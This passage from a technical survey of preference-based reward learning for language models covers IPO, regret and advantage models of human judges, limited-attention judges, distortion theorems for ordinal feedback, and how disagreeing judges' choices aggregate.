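average of (h − 1/(2λ))², where h = ln[π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)] − ln[π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)].

h measures how far the policy has shifted from the reference towards the chosen response. Every comparison pulls h towards the same target. If judges split 80 to 20, the opposing labels partly cancel and h settles at 60% of the target. If they are unanimous, h reaches the target and stops. Win rates span a much narrower range than log-odds, so developers would normally use a smaller λ with IPO. At λ = 0.1, a unanimous winner gets 99.3% of the probability.

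Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on three possible responses, with one comparison per pair and a consistent ranking. DPO put all its probability on the top response at every λ they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as λ increased. These problems were tiny and had no prompts or text, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but don't show that IPO trains better language models.

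Later papers describe the drawbacks of IPO's uniform target. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO's loss is equivalent to treating every label as a 62–38 split in favour of the chosen response. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a uniform target exaggerates the difference between nearly equal responses and understates it when one is far better. For example, a corrected spelling and a corrected drug dose would have the same target if judges were unanimous about both.

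*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. With either IPO or DPO, cutting both probabilities to a tenth leaves the loss unchanged, even though it moves the lost probability to responses that nobody compared.

IPO doesn't assume that scores explain the preferences, but its result still depends on which responses people compare, because it averages each response's win rate over the sampled opponents. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) expresses IPO's best policy as a function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference policy. In the cycle above, the three responses have equal average win rates if the opponents are drawn evenly. If 60% of opponents are C and 20% each are A and B, the average win rates are 34% for A, 66% for B and 50%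 for C, so IPO favours B. Other objectives deal with cycles more directly.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Judges may also be evaluating something other than total reward. When people compare fragments of behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each fragment, a sum called the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people instead judge how good the decisions in each fragment were.

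Suppose an agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One fragment shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each fragment equally often. Most people would presumably choose the one where the agent gets closer.

Let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if the agent acts as well as possible from then on, and Q\*(s, a) the expected return if it first takes action a. The regret of a fragment is

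sum over its steps of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a).

A fragment's regret is zero if every action in it was the best available. The two steps away from the goal have a regret of 4, because the agent wastes those two steps and then needs two more to walk back. In the regret model, a judge chooses the first fragment over the second with probability σ(regret of second − regret of first).

Using regret also removes the effect of luck. For the parcel robot, the lift returns 7.2 on average and the stairs return 6, so taking the stairs has a regret of 1.2 and taking the lift has a regret of zero, even on a day when it sticks. With β = 1, a judge who adds up rewards prefers the stairs to a stuck lift 99.8% of the time, while a judge who goes by regret prefers the stuck lift 77% of the time, because taking it was the right decision.

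Error-free judgements of returns can't show whether the lift is worth the risk of getting stuck. Error-free judgements of regret can, because they favour both lift journeys, working and stuck, over the stairs. Knox and colleagues prove in general that unlimited regret judgements identify the set of best policies, with or without noise. The proof makes the strong assumption that the judges already know which decisions are best, which here would require knowing how often the lift sticks.

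To find out how people judge, Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost one point per step on ordinary road and two on brick. Coins added a point and roadblocks subtracted one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned the rules, with points presented as dollars, and played the game. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of fragments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

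| Model of the judges | Average loss on held-out choices | Equivalent probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people's choices better than the partial-return model did, though neither predicted them well. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the fragment that left the van better placed than it had been at the start. This is direct evidence against the partial-return model, regardless of the exact form of the regret model.

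The researchers also trained policies on these preferences. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret model did so more often with between 18 and 90. If anything, the comparison favored partial return, because the researchers had collected part of the data solely to improve its results. Without that part, its policies did worse than random driving. The study covers a single simple game in which every judge had been taught the true rewards.

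### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is puzzling that reward models based on partial return have worked so well. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. The training loss is the same for both models of the judge. The network learns whatever number, added up over a fragment, explains the choices. If the choices come from regret, that number is the optimal advantage,

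A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

The best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and the others have negative advantages. For the robot, the lift has an advantage of 0 and the stairs have an advantage of −1.2.

Developers then use these numbers as rewards. If the numbers are the exact advantage, the best policies are unchanged, because an agent that always takes the best action collects zero and no agent can collect more. The exact advantage is the true reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. It makes learning easier because the immediate reward already shows which action is best. In tests on small grid worlds, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward. Skipping the reinforcement learning stage and picking the action with the highest score would have been simpler still.

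Comparisons between fragments of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step's score, and this causes problems when the scores are a learned approximation. If the constant makes every score 0.5 too high, an agent that treats the scores as rewards gains 0.5 for each well-chosen step, so it does best by going in circles and never finishing. If the scores are 0.5 too low, every step has a negative score, and the agent may end the episode any way it can.

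Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 tests in grid worlds. In 75 of them, using the scores as rewards gave a different result from picking the highest-scoring action. In 73 of those 75, whether the agent could gain by going round a loop correctly predicted the direction of the difference. A partial remedy is to include fragments that continue past the end of an episode, with every step after the end worth zero. This gives the scores a fixed reference point and moves the best action's score in each state closer to zero.

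The same reinterpretation applies to chatbots. Developers usually treat each reply as a separate task and ignore its effect on the rest of the conversation. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a clarifying question is worth little until the user answers it. If judges have taken the likely course of the conversation into account, the score is an advantage and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code would be the same in both cases, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) likewise notes that the main method for fine-tuning language models can be derived from either assumption about how people judge.

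The difference matters when the environment changes, because an advantage is specific to one environment and the best behaviour in it. In a building where the lift sticks every other day, the stairs are better by 1.5, but the learned scores still favour the lift by 1.2. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that partial return is safe to assume, since even their remedy often left an arbitrary bias towards ending or prolonging episodes.

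### Judges with limited attention

A judge who is looking for the right thing may still fail to notice it. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models this by letting both attention and bias differ from pair to pair:

ln[P(A chosen) / P(B chosen)] = η + β(r(A) − r(B)).

Here r is the reward that a judge would assign after careful thought. The multiplier β measures how much of the difference in r between two answers the judge notices, and the default η covers tendencies unrelated to that difference, such as picking whichever answer comes first. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that β is the same for every pair and that η is zero.

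Unlike variation in β between prompts, variation in β between pairs of responses to the same prompt can make the reward model rank those responses in the wrong order. In one of the paper's examples, responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults.

| Pair | True gap | Attention, β | Judges who choose the better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
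| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but when each pair is sampled equally, the fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. This happens because the best fit must match each response's total number of wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times and B about 128, because judges so easily see that B is better than C. A policy trained on these scores would prefer B to A, even though most judges who compared the two directly preferred A.

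Judges' biases can distort the learned reward without worsening the model's fit. Suppose judges favour confident answers as if confidence added 0.5 to the reward. A cautious answer with a true reward of 1 then gets a score of 1, and a confident one with a true reward of 0.8 gets 1.3. Scores that include this bonus reproduce every win rate exactly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned the intended reward.

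The paper's Proposition 3 shows how little the choices establish by themselves. Suppose 70% of judges choose A over B, which makes the log-odds 0.85. All of the following explanations fit:

- A is better by 0.85, and judges give the difference full attention (β = 1).
- A is better by 8.5, but judges barely notice (β = 0.1).
- B is better by 1, judges notice half of it (β = 0.5), and a default of 1.35 favours A.

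The same construction works for any number of responses, so any proposed rewards can fit the data under some set of defaults. If there are no defaults, the majority choice in each pair identifies the better response, but not how much better it is.

An even split may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw that most judges overlook. Even if β is known and there are no defaults, low attention greatly increases the number of labels needed. If the true gap is 2 and a developer wants to know which response is better with at most a 10% chance of error, the developer needs at least 64 labels at β = 0.1 and at least 6,400 at β = 0.01.

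Resolving the ambiguity requires another measurement or a change in how people judge. The paper examines an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. Because the true gap was known, each person's β could be measured directly, and it varied sixfold. A single choice contained 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, and the response time contained 0.035. People also tended to choose the bar they had looked at longer. One extra second of looking at a bar was associated with a 0.91 rise in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as large as the effect of a full step in the true gap, though people may look longer at an option because they are already inclined to choose it.

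## How far from the best policy can ordering alone leave an agent?

Even a judge who never makes a mistake reports only which response is better. That would be enough to identify the best policy if a policy could give the best response to every prompt. Real policies can't, so training improves some responses at the expense of others, and an ordering doesn't show which improvements are worth most.

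### Different priorities, identical data

Whitfill and Slocum prove an impossibility theorem about this trade-off (Theorem 4.1). No algorithm that learns only from ordinal comparisons can always find the best policy that training could produce. However many comparisons it has, it picks the wrong policy for some priorities.

The proof needs only two policies, π₁ and π₂, which differ on two prompts. Suppose π₁ gives a better answer to a medical question and π₂ writes a better letter. A hospital would prefer π₁ and a publisher would prefer π₂. The hospital and the publisher agree on which answer and which letter are better, so they would label every comparison the same way. The algorithm would therefore return the same policy to both, which would be the wrong one for either the hospital or the publisher.

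In the paper's example, model A corrects a critical medical error, which is worth 100, and model B makes two stylistic improvements worth 0.2 each. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A's total gain is 100 and B's is 0.4. If the medical correction were worth only 0.1, the comparisons would have the same results, but B would be the better model. The theorem concerns a single developer whose priorities can't be inferred from the comparisons, so disagreement between people plays no part.

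Comparisons between gambles wouldn't help if each gamble involved responses to only one prompt. They would reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between responses to that prompt, but the hospital and the publisher can agree on those too in the proof. The data would still lack a common unit for comparing gaps across prompts. The developer could compare the two models directly, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a person might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose models.

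Such trade-offs seem to be common in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. On those prompts, the probability of the rejected response had risen relative to that of the chosen one. Some of the labels may have been wrong, so some of these shifts may not have made the model worse.

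### Post-training as routing

Zhao and colleagues estimate the size of the loss, which Theorem 4.1 doesn't give, using a simplified picture of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. In it, a pretrained model has m strategies, such as answering directly or checking every step. The model turns each prompt into one of a limited number of internal representations, and a routing rule assigns a strategy, or a random mix of strategies, to each representation. Post-training can change the representations and the routing but can't add strategies.

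Error-free rankings would be enough if every prompt had its own representation, because the model could use the top-ranked strategy for each prompt. But there are far more prompts than representations, since two versions of the same mathematics problem count as different prompts. Prompts that share a representation must also share a strategy, even when their best strategies differ. The developer then has to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another, even with a single perfect judge and unlimited data.

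Zhao and colleagues base this picture on evidence that post-training mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. Later experiments only partly support it. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small language model two methods for solving arithmetic puzzles, each suited to one type of puzzle. At first the model chose between the methods at random. Reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers taught it to match the method to the puzzle, raising its accuracy to at least 95%, but it didn't develop any new methods. Because the model could tell the two types of puzzle apart, it didn't need to compromise, and a ranking of the methods for each type would have been enough.

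In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) did find that reinforcement learning can produce new methods. They trained a model on the single steps of a symbol-rewriting task, then rewarded correct final answers to a set of puzzles. Solving 40% of the puzzles one step at a time would have exceeded the limit on answer length, and the model learned to merge several steps into one. Before reinforcement learning, it failed the two hardest groups of puzzles even with 1,024 attempts per puzzle, but afterwards it reliably solved them within 16. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities may depend on the model's state beforehand.

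The routing picture therefore leaves out whatever a developer could gain from new strategies. The trade-off between prompts doesn't depend on that picture, since Whitfill and Slocum's proof makes no assumption about how the policy works internally.

### A strategy that never comes first

Suppose a model can't distinguish between three prompts and has to use one strategy for all of them. These utilities fit Example 3.2 in Zhao and colleagues' paper:

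| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. A beats both rivals on the first two prompts and neither on the third, so it gets 4 points. C is a compromise strategy that does well on every prompt but is never the best. It beats one rival on each prompt, so it gets 3 points. The Borda count picks A, although C has the highest total utility.

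RLHF leads to the same choice if its reward model can't distinguish the prompts either. When judges compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by total wins, which is the Borda count. If the reward model could distinguish the prompts, the judges' choices it was fitted to would be unanimous on each one. The gaps it learned would then depend on how the developers regularised it, and the policy might end up with any of the three strategies.

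A different voting rule wouldn't help. A also wins by simple majority, since it beats each rival on two of the three prompts. And if C were worth 0.1 on every prompt, the rankings would be the same, but A would be the right choice, with a total utility of 2 against C's 0.3. A is arguably the cautious choice. Given the utilities of A and B, choosing A can lose at most a third of the best total, whereas choosing C could lose nearly all of it.

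### How the loss grows with the number of strategies

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. Their Theorem 3.3 shows that if there are far more prompts than strategies or representations, then for any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns from error-free comparisons, some utility function makes the distortion at least a constant times √m. Wang and colleagues had shown that error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best policy. This theorem shows that the failure can also be large, whichever pretrained model is used.

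The proof constructs a utility function that defeats the algorithm. With 100 strategies, it works like this:

1. Divide the prompts at random into 10 groups. If there are enough prompts, some division gives every representation a similar number of prompts from each group, however the model assigns prompts to representations.
2. Let the prompts in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, those in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. The other strategies follow in a fixed order.
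3. Run the algorithm on these rankings. For each representation, the resulting policy must give at least one of the 10 favourites a probability of 10% or less.
4. Now set the utilities. On the prompts that rank this neglected favourite first, it is worth almost 1 and everything else is worth almost nothing. On all other prompts, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings.

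The trained policy has an average utility of about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A policy that used the neglected favourite for each representation would get 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor would be about 51. The strategies' utilities sum to 1 on every prompt, so the result doesn't depend on some prompts having larger totals than others.

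The groups in this construction are random, so the best strategy for a prompt follows no pattern that the model could learn. In real tasks, similar prompts usually call for similar strategies. The general version of the theorem also accounts for the model's capacity. Let n be the number of prompts, and let the capacity c be the number of representations plus the logarithm of the number of ways the model could assign prompts to them. Ignoring constants, the guaranteed loss factor can't exceed √(n/c). With a million prompts and a capacity of 10,000, the limit is 10, however many strategies there are.

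A ratio also depends on where zero lies, which a positive affine transformation can change. Adding 1 to every utility in the example would turn 0.019 and 0.109 into 1.019 and 1.109, so the factor would fall from 5.7 to 1.09 while the absolute loss stayed at 0.09. Distortion is informative only if zero utility has a definite meaning, such as a worthless answer.

### Mistakes that hide the stakes

Theorem 3.3 assumes judges who never err, and noisy choices can reveal the sizes of gaps that error-free choices hide. Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 3.4 shows that noise doesn't always help. It assumes a Bradley–Terry model with linear scores, in which

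P(A chosen over B) = r(A) / (r(A) + r(B)).

Multiplying every utility on one prompt by the same number doesn't change these probabilities, because the number cancels. The choices therefore don't show how much is at stake on each prompt.

Suppose a model must use the same strategy, either careful or brisk, on two prompts. On a medical question, the careful strategy has a utility of 0.9 and the brisk one 0.1. On a casual question, the careful strategy has a utility of 0.01 and the brisk one 0.09. Judges choose the better response 90% of the time on both. The careful strategy has the higher total utility, 0.91 to 0.19. If the medical utilities were ten times smaller and the casual ones ten times larger, the judges would choose with the same frequencies, but the brisk strategy would be better by 0.91 to 0.19.

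Under this model, the distortion can grow in proportion to m, up to logarithmic factors. This is about as bad as ignoring the data, because a policy that picks strategies at random uses the best one for each prompt with probability 1/m and so gets at least 1/m of the best possible utility.

The linear model is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with ln r in place of r and β = 1. The offset on each prompt can't be identified from comparisons, but it doesn't matter when the agent should maximise the average of the fitted scores. When the true utility is the exponential of the score, the offset multiplies every utility on that prompt, and the agent needs its value. Both cases fit the same choice frequencies, so the comparisons can't distinguish them. A developer would need other evidence, such as choices between gambles that involve more than one prompt.

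Defenders of comparisons can reply that neither theorem applies to the usual version of the model, in which β is known and equal on every prompt. Enough comparisons of each pair then reveal all the utility gaps in a common unit, and these gaps determine the best policy. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make this point in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, where they say that repeated comparisons from a single set of utilities would allow "a perfect distortion of 1".

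Informative noise helps even if the algorithm pools comparisons from prompts it can't tell apart. In the three-prompt example with β = 5, judges choose A over C 62% of the time on the first two prompts but only 1% of the time on the third. C therefore wins 58% of its pooled comparisons with A, and a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks C first. It would rank A first only if judges were consistent enough to choose A over C more than 80% of the time on each of the first two prompts.

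Gölz and colleagues also study pooled comparisons from people with different utilities, and their bounds apply to a set of indistinguishable prompts too. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the best method they study has a distortion of about 2.5 at β = 5, however many options there are. So the growth with m in Theorems 3.3 and 3.4 comes from what those theorems assume about the noise. Zhao and colleagues doubt that noise measures the strength of preferences in reasoning tasks, and note that developers can't generally verify the Bradley–Terry model.

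### Worst cases and typical cases

An adversary chooses the utilities in these theorems, so the results don't show how much a developer should expect to lose. *Beyond the worst case* (Caragiannis and Fehrs, 2023) studies elections in which each voter's value for each candidate is random. In post-training, prompts correspond to voters and strategies to candidates.

If the values are spread evenly between two non-negative numbers, the average distortion is at most 2 even when the winner is chosen at random, because a random winner is worth the midpoint of the range on average and no strategy can be worth more than the top of it. When nearly all values are zero and a rare few are 1, the average distortion of any voting rule can grow in proportion to the number of candidate strategies. The one strategy that matters ranks first on one prompt, but other strategies rank first on thousands of prompts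 where every strategy is worth zero.

Ordering alone therefore leaves an agent furthest from the best policy when high stakes are rare, as with one dangerous medical error among many questions of style. Assuming independent random values probably overstates the problem, though, because a good strategy usually helps on many prompts, and the rankings would show that.

### Repair by a few utility queries

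Zhao and colleagues consider adding a small number of utility judgements the most promising remedy. Their Theorem 3.5 comes from Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019). *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* proves that about log² m utility queries per voter, together with complete rankings, keep the distortion below a constant. In the analogy with post-training, this means log² m queries for every prompt.

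The method, Acceptable Range Voting, queries the utility of the top-ranked strategy on each prompt and sets k thresholds at decreasing fractions of that utility. Because the strategies are already ranked, binary search quickly finds the last one that reaches each threshold. The method values each strategy at the highest threshold it reaches, or zero if it reaches none, and picks the strategy with the highest total over all prompts.

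This takes about k log₂ m queries per prompt, and the distortion is at most 2m^(1/(k+1)). With k = log₂ m, the distortion is below 4. For 1,024 strategies, that means 10 thresholds and about 100 queries per prompt, while producing the ranking would take nearly 9,000 comparisons. For 16 strategies, the formula gives 17 queries, including the one about the top strategy, so the developer could ask for all 16 utilities directly with one query fewer.

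In the three-prompt example, two thresholds would be 0.69 and 0.48 of the top utility. C reaches the higher one on every prompt, so the method counts it as 0.69 each time. C's total is 2.08 and A's is 2, so the method correctly picks C.

Amanatidis and colleagues prove the guarantee for choosing a single winner. The argument extends to routing because the model's available policies include using the same strategy for every prompt. If the answers are inexact but each is within a constant factor of the truth, the distortion is still bounded, though by a larger constant.

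Judges can also answer simpler questions, such as whether one response is at least three times as good as another. These answers reveal only ratios within a prompt, just as choices do in the linear Bradley–Terry model. Amanatidis and colleagues therefore have to assume that the utilities on every prompt add up to the same total, which rules out prompts with unusually high stakes.

Fewer queries may be enough. Caragiannis and Fehrs prove that constant worst-case distortion requires at least on the order of log m queries per voter, and *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture that this many is enough. In random elections where every value is 0 or 1, one query per voter keeps the average distortion constant. These elections include those with rare, high stakes, where rankings alone do badly.

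Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking judges to declare a tie unless one response is much better. In the three-prompt example, A and C would tie on the first two prompts, and B and C would tie on the third. If a tie counts as half a win, C would get 4.5 points, A 3 and B 1.5. Declaring ties this way works only if a coarse standard, such as success or failure, captures what the developer cares about.

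### Is backtracking a compromise strategy?

A language model backtracks when it questions or redoes a step in its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is a compromise strategy, because it wastes time on many prompts but leads to the right answer on others. They used a language model to classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to ten problems, and found that the vast majority of it served no purpose. They infer that the model can't distinguish necessary backtracking from unnecessary backtracking. Another possible explanation is that training rewards correct answers without penalizing unnecessary checking.

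To test whether comparisons would discourage backtracking, they took 50 questions each from the MATH and LiveBench benchmarks and sampled ten answers to each question from Gemini 2.0 Flash. For each question, they kept one correct answer with backtracking and one without, where possible. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the judge, with either typical RLHF labelling instructions or a short request to choose the better response.

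| Benchmark | Instructions | Judge prefers direct answer | Judge prefers backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Typical | 78% | 22% |
| MATH | Short | 94% | 6% |
| LiveBench | Typical | 52% | 41% |
| LiveBench | Short | 70% | 30% |

Length explains some of this, because the researchers compared the shortest direct answer with the longest answer that backtracked. When they used the shortest answer of each kind, the preference for direct answers on MATH under short instructions fell from 94% to 78%. Direct answers still won in all four conditions. The samples were small, and the LiveBench percentages are consistent with only 27 usable pairs. The result under typical instructions would then be 14 to 11, with two undecided.

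The judge was a language model, and the researchers didn't train a policy on its choices. More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct. That excludes the questions on which backtracking is most useful, where only the answer that backtracks is correct. A real preference dataset would include such questions, and judges who noticed the error in the other answer would choose the one that backtracked.

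Whether comparisons would suppress backtracking depends on how often it rescues the answer. Suppose judges always choose backtracking when it does, and choose it 22% of the time otherwise, as in the MATH result under typical instructions. Backtracking then wins most of the pooled comparisons only if it rescues more than 36% of answers. If an unnecessary detour is a tenth as bad as a wrong answer, backtracking is worthwhile once it rescues more than 9%. Between 9% and 36%, comparisons would favour the worse strategy, as the theory predicts. With the LiveBench result under typical instructions, counting each undecided pair as half a win, that range shrinks to between 9% and 10%, so comparisons would nearly always favour the better strategy.

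## What do comparisons add up to when the people judging disagree?

The results so far assume that all the judges share one set of utilities. Suppose instead that 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 2 units, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. Everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. The majority choose A 88% of the time and the minority almost never do, so A's share of the comparisons is

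0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 0.528.

A reward model fitted to these choices scores A higher than B by ln(0.528/0.472), or 0.11, but B is better on average by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8 units.

The strength of the minority's preference barely affects the result. If the minority preferred B by 1,000 units, A's share would fall by only 0.002 percentage points. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes this bias as a system of weights. If utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, the fitted reward is proportional to a weighted average of people's utilities. A person's weight is the average of p(1 − p) across pairs, where p is the probability that they choose one response over the other. Someone evenly split on every pair has a weight of 0.25, and someone 99% sure on every pair has a weight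 of about 0.01.

With a third response, C, the group stops following the Bradley–Terry model at all.

| Response | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 2 |

A beats B 53% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If the group followed the model, the odds would multiply and A would beat C 72% of the time. Instead, A beats C 53% of the time, even though every member follows the model exactly.

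### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's answer but isn't an input to the reward model. This includes the judge's identity, the instructions the judge was following, and the random errors in a single person's judgement.

In their illustration, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' preferences. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which slightly helps most users and badly hurts those who need the grant.

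By their Theorem 3.1, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, here meaning a response's average chance of beating the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equal sampling of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The fit also includes a small penalty on large scores so that a finite best fit always exists. The result holds because each response's predicted total wins under the best fit match its actual total, apart from a small correction for the penalty, and a higher score predicts more wins.

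If each pair in the table is compared 100 times, A wins about 106 times in total, B 117 and C 77, so the fit ranks B first. It ranked A above B when those were the only two responses, so adding C, which is nobody's favourite, reversed their order.

The Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. This gives less weight to extreme utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this a fault in the Pell Grant case but warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

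Comparisons still rank responses by average utility under some kinds of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for cases where people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with mild conditions on the distribution's shape. Aouad and colleagues assume only symmetry, meaning that deviations above and below the average are equally likely. Under that assumption, if one response wins most of its comparisons with another, it has the higher average utility. Their sign estimator trains the reward model to match as many individual choices as possible, instead of fitting the win rates. In simulations with artificial personas based on real users, its results differed from the population's average preferences on 8% of pairs, compared with 12% for the usual fit.

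The 60–40 split isn't symmetric, so the sign estimator would also choose A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every algorithm that sees only anonymous comparisons ranks average utilities incorrectly for some population.

### A reason to misreport

The Borda count can also reward judges who lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example with 15 voters and four options, here called J, K, L and M.

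In a vote over four options, each voter gives 4 points to their favourite, then 3, 2 and 1 to the rest in order. One voter's true order is J, K, L, M. If everyone votes honestly, L beats K by 52 points to 51. If that voter submits K, J, M, L instead, K beats L by 52 to 51, a result the voter prefers. In a comparison dataset, the voter would tell the same lie by choosing K over J and M over L.

Other voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three options can win, any rule that always picks a single winner from voters' rankings either sometimes rewards lying or lets one voter always decide the winner. The encyclopedia notes that to benefit from lying, a voter must know in detail how others will vote, which judges rarely do. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that never reward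 lying. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one person drawn at random.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that predict a distribution of utilities for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean, m(y), and a standard deviation, s(y), and assumes that

P(y chosen over y′) = Φ((m(y) − m(y′)) / √(s(y)² + s(y′)²)),

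where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training maximises the probability of the recorded choices, as before. If the means differ by 1, the better response wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% when both are 2. A second version, the categorical model, predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced utility values.

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some judges were told to choose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input doesn't include which instruction applied. This matters for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer, because the harmful answer is often the more helpful one. The jailbreak rate below is the share of these prompts for which the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary pairs in which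 it gave the higher score to the response that judges chose as more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
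| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions score a response by the 1st percentile of its predicted distribution, so a response that judges disagree about gets a low score. The improvement comes from this caution, since both new models did worse than the single-score model when they scored responses by the average. The predicted spread also shows that the dataset mixes two standards. In the mean-and-spread model, the text explained 89% of the variation in utility for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined.

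Separate utility distributions for each step of a plan don't record which users like which steps. Suppose half the users like steps 1 and 3, and the other half like only step 2. Each step then has the same distribution of utilities. But a plan with steps 1 and 2 gives every user one step they like, while a plan with steps 1 and 3 gives half the users two and the rest none. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) address this in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* by learning a set of complete reward functions, which should include one for each group. They note that the problem doesn't arise when the agent chooses a single response.

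### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the worst-case loss from disagreement. In their setting, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. The developer has unlimited comparisons but can't tell which people have similar utilities. Distortion is the same worst-case ratio as before, with utility averaged over people instead of prompts and only permitted policies counted as achievable. The bounds depend on

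D = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D²; at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |

The goal of Nash learning is a policy that wins at least half the time against every permitted rival. With a KL limit, the permitted rivals are the policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. If training uses a KL penalty instead, the trained policy still wins at least half the time against any policy that is no further from the reference than it is.

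If people choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, β is 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning then achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Without a KL limit, RLHF is guaranteed only 18%.

An example with β = 5 shows why no method can beat D. Suppose 19.9% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. When judges compare the special response with another, the minority nearly always choose it and the majority choose it 38% of the time, so it wins exactly half its comparisons. The other responses are equally good, so comparisons between them also split evenly, and a developer can't tell from the data which response is special. The special response has an average utility of 0.199, and each of the others has 0.080. With many responses, the developer will almost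 certainly choose one of the others, whose average utility is lower by a factor of nearly 2.5.

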